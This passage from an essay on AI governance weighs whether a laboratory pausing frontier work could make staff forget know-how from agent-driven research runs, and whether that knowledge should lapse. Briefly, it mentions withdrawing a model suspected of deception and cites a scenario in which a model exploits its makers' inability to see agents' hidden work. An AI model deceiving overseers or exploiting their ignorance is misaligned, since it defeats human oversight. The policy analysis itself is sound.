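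That law kept information from outsiders while people at Los Alamos went on using it, so the secrecy didn't make them unlearn anything. An AI laboratory would have to keep the information from its own staff too. They would still remember some of the methods and know that the rest were possible, and an older model might be able to fill in the details. Restricting access would work best for information that nobody had read, such as the thousands of ideas that the agents had tried and rejected.

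Sealing the logs could also seriously harm safety research. If the laboratory withdrew the model because it suspected deception, the logs would be the best evidence of what went wrong. The laboratory could let a few investigators read them, but they would also learn the methods. Deleting everything would avoid that problem, but nobody could investigate afterwards.

Breaking up the team that worked on the run would weaken a different kind of know-how, its shared habits for deciding which results to trust and whom to consult. Each person would keep most of their own skill for some time, and managers could bring them back together, as Anthropic could with the staff it has moved. Anthropic's transfers should help safety research, because people who have trained frontier models know how such models go wrong. But alignment work also gives them a reason to keep practising their skills. If the laboratory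 wanted them to forget, it would have to give them unrelated work, and its safety teams would lose their help.

Ending apprenticeship would be slower still. The laboratory would stop assigning newcomers to experienced engineers in the work it wanted to abandon, and the skill would fade as those engineers retired. Someone who learned it at 30 might teach it for another 35 years. Newcomers can also learn from a model, as junior staff at Anthropic already do, so banning only human teachers would leave a large gap. Ending apprenticeship would also mean that fewer young safety researchers had experience of the systems they studied. That would matter most during a halt of several decades, which is meant to give their field time to mature.

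### Keeping staff from learning in the first place

A laboratory can keep people from learning a new method much more easily than it can make them forget one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes that companies file a fingerprint of each new checkpoint's weights with an auditor, then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use a particular checkpoint early, for instance to counter another model already causing damage.

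The rule is meant to leave time for tests, but it would also keep most researchers from learning the new model's methods before the company decided whether to keep it. If the company withdrew the model during the wait, only the testers would have much to forget. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stronger rule, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. Researchers would then be used to working with older models, so withdrawing one that was only a few months old would hardly disrupt their work.

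The company could keep training later checkpoints during annawang's wait, because banning this might lead it to save fewer checkpoints for the testers. Agents could also produce new methods during the tests, and the testers would see them. The rule therefore limits how many people learn about a model's methods, but some people have to learn enough to judge whether the model is safe.

Once an accelerated run was under way, a laboratory could go further by having agents do the research out of sight and showing staff only the final scores. This would probably be the most effective way to limit what people retained. It would also be the most dangerous, because staff could not check work they were not allowed to see. In *AI 2027*, a model exploits this kind of ignorance in its makers. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" to let AI build successive models without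 human intervention or understanding. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, so more people would learn how the work was done.

### Whether the know-how should lapse

People who want a long halt have good reason to want some of this knowledge to disappear. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 40 hypothetical improvements in the earlier example, which made training 3.26 times as efficient, would equal a little more than a year of ordinary progress. If staff remembered them all, a run just under the legal limit would produce a more capable model than it could without them, and a secret project would need fewer chips and be harder for inspectors to detect.

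Loss of skill could also slow down a country that abandoned the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that such a country could move quickly if it still had plenty of chips, but engineers who were out of practice would make more mistakes, giving other governments longer to respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi described this friction, but the draft sensibly relies on monitoring chips instead. Nobody knows how much delay forgetting would cause, and the permitted runs would keep many engineers in practice.

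If only one laboratory let its knowledge lapse, the benefit would be much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The laboratory's staff could also take what they knew to a rival.

The main reason to keep the know-how is safety. Someone who has never seen a large run fail may not recognise the early signs that a model is learning the wrong thing. Inspections need people who can tell an ordinary training job from a disguised forbidden one. The draft's possible conditions for ending the halt include years of success in alignment research, and the researchers would need realistic models to work on. If the halt did end, a generation that had only read about frontier training would have to relearn it by trial and error on very powerful systems, which would be risky.

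A laboratory could try to keep the skills needed to understand and repair models while discarding the newest ways of making them more capable. It would need a small group that still trained models under supervision, since the American test programme suggests that exercises and a list of retirees are not enough. But the two kinds of knowledge often overlap. For example, a method that keeps a large training run stable makes the run easier to study and a larger model cheaper to build.
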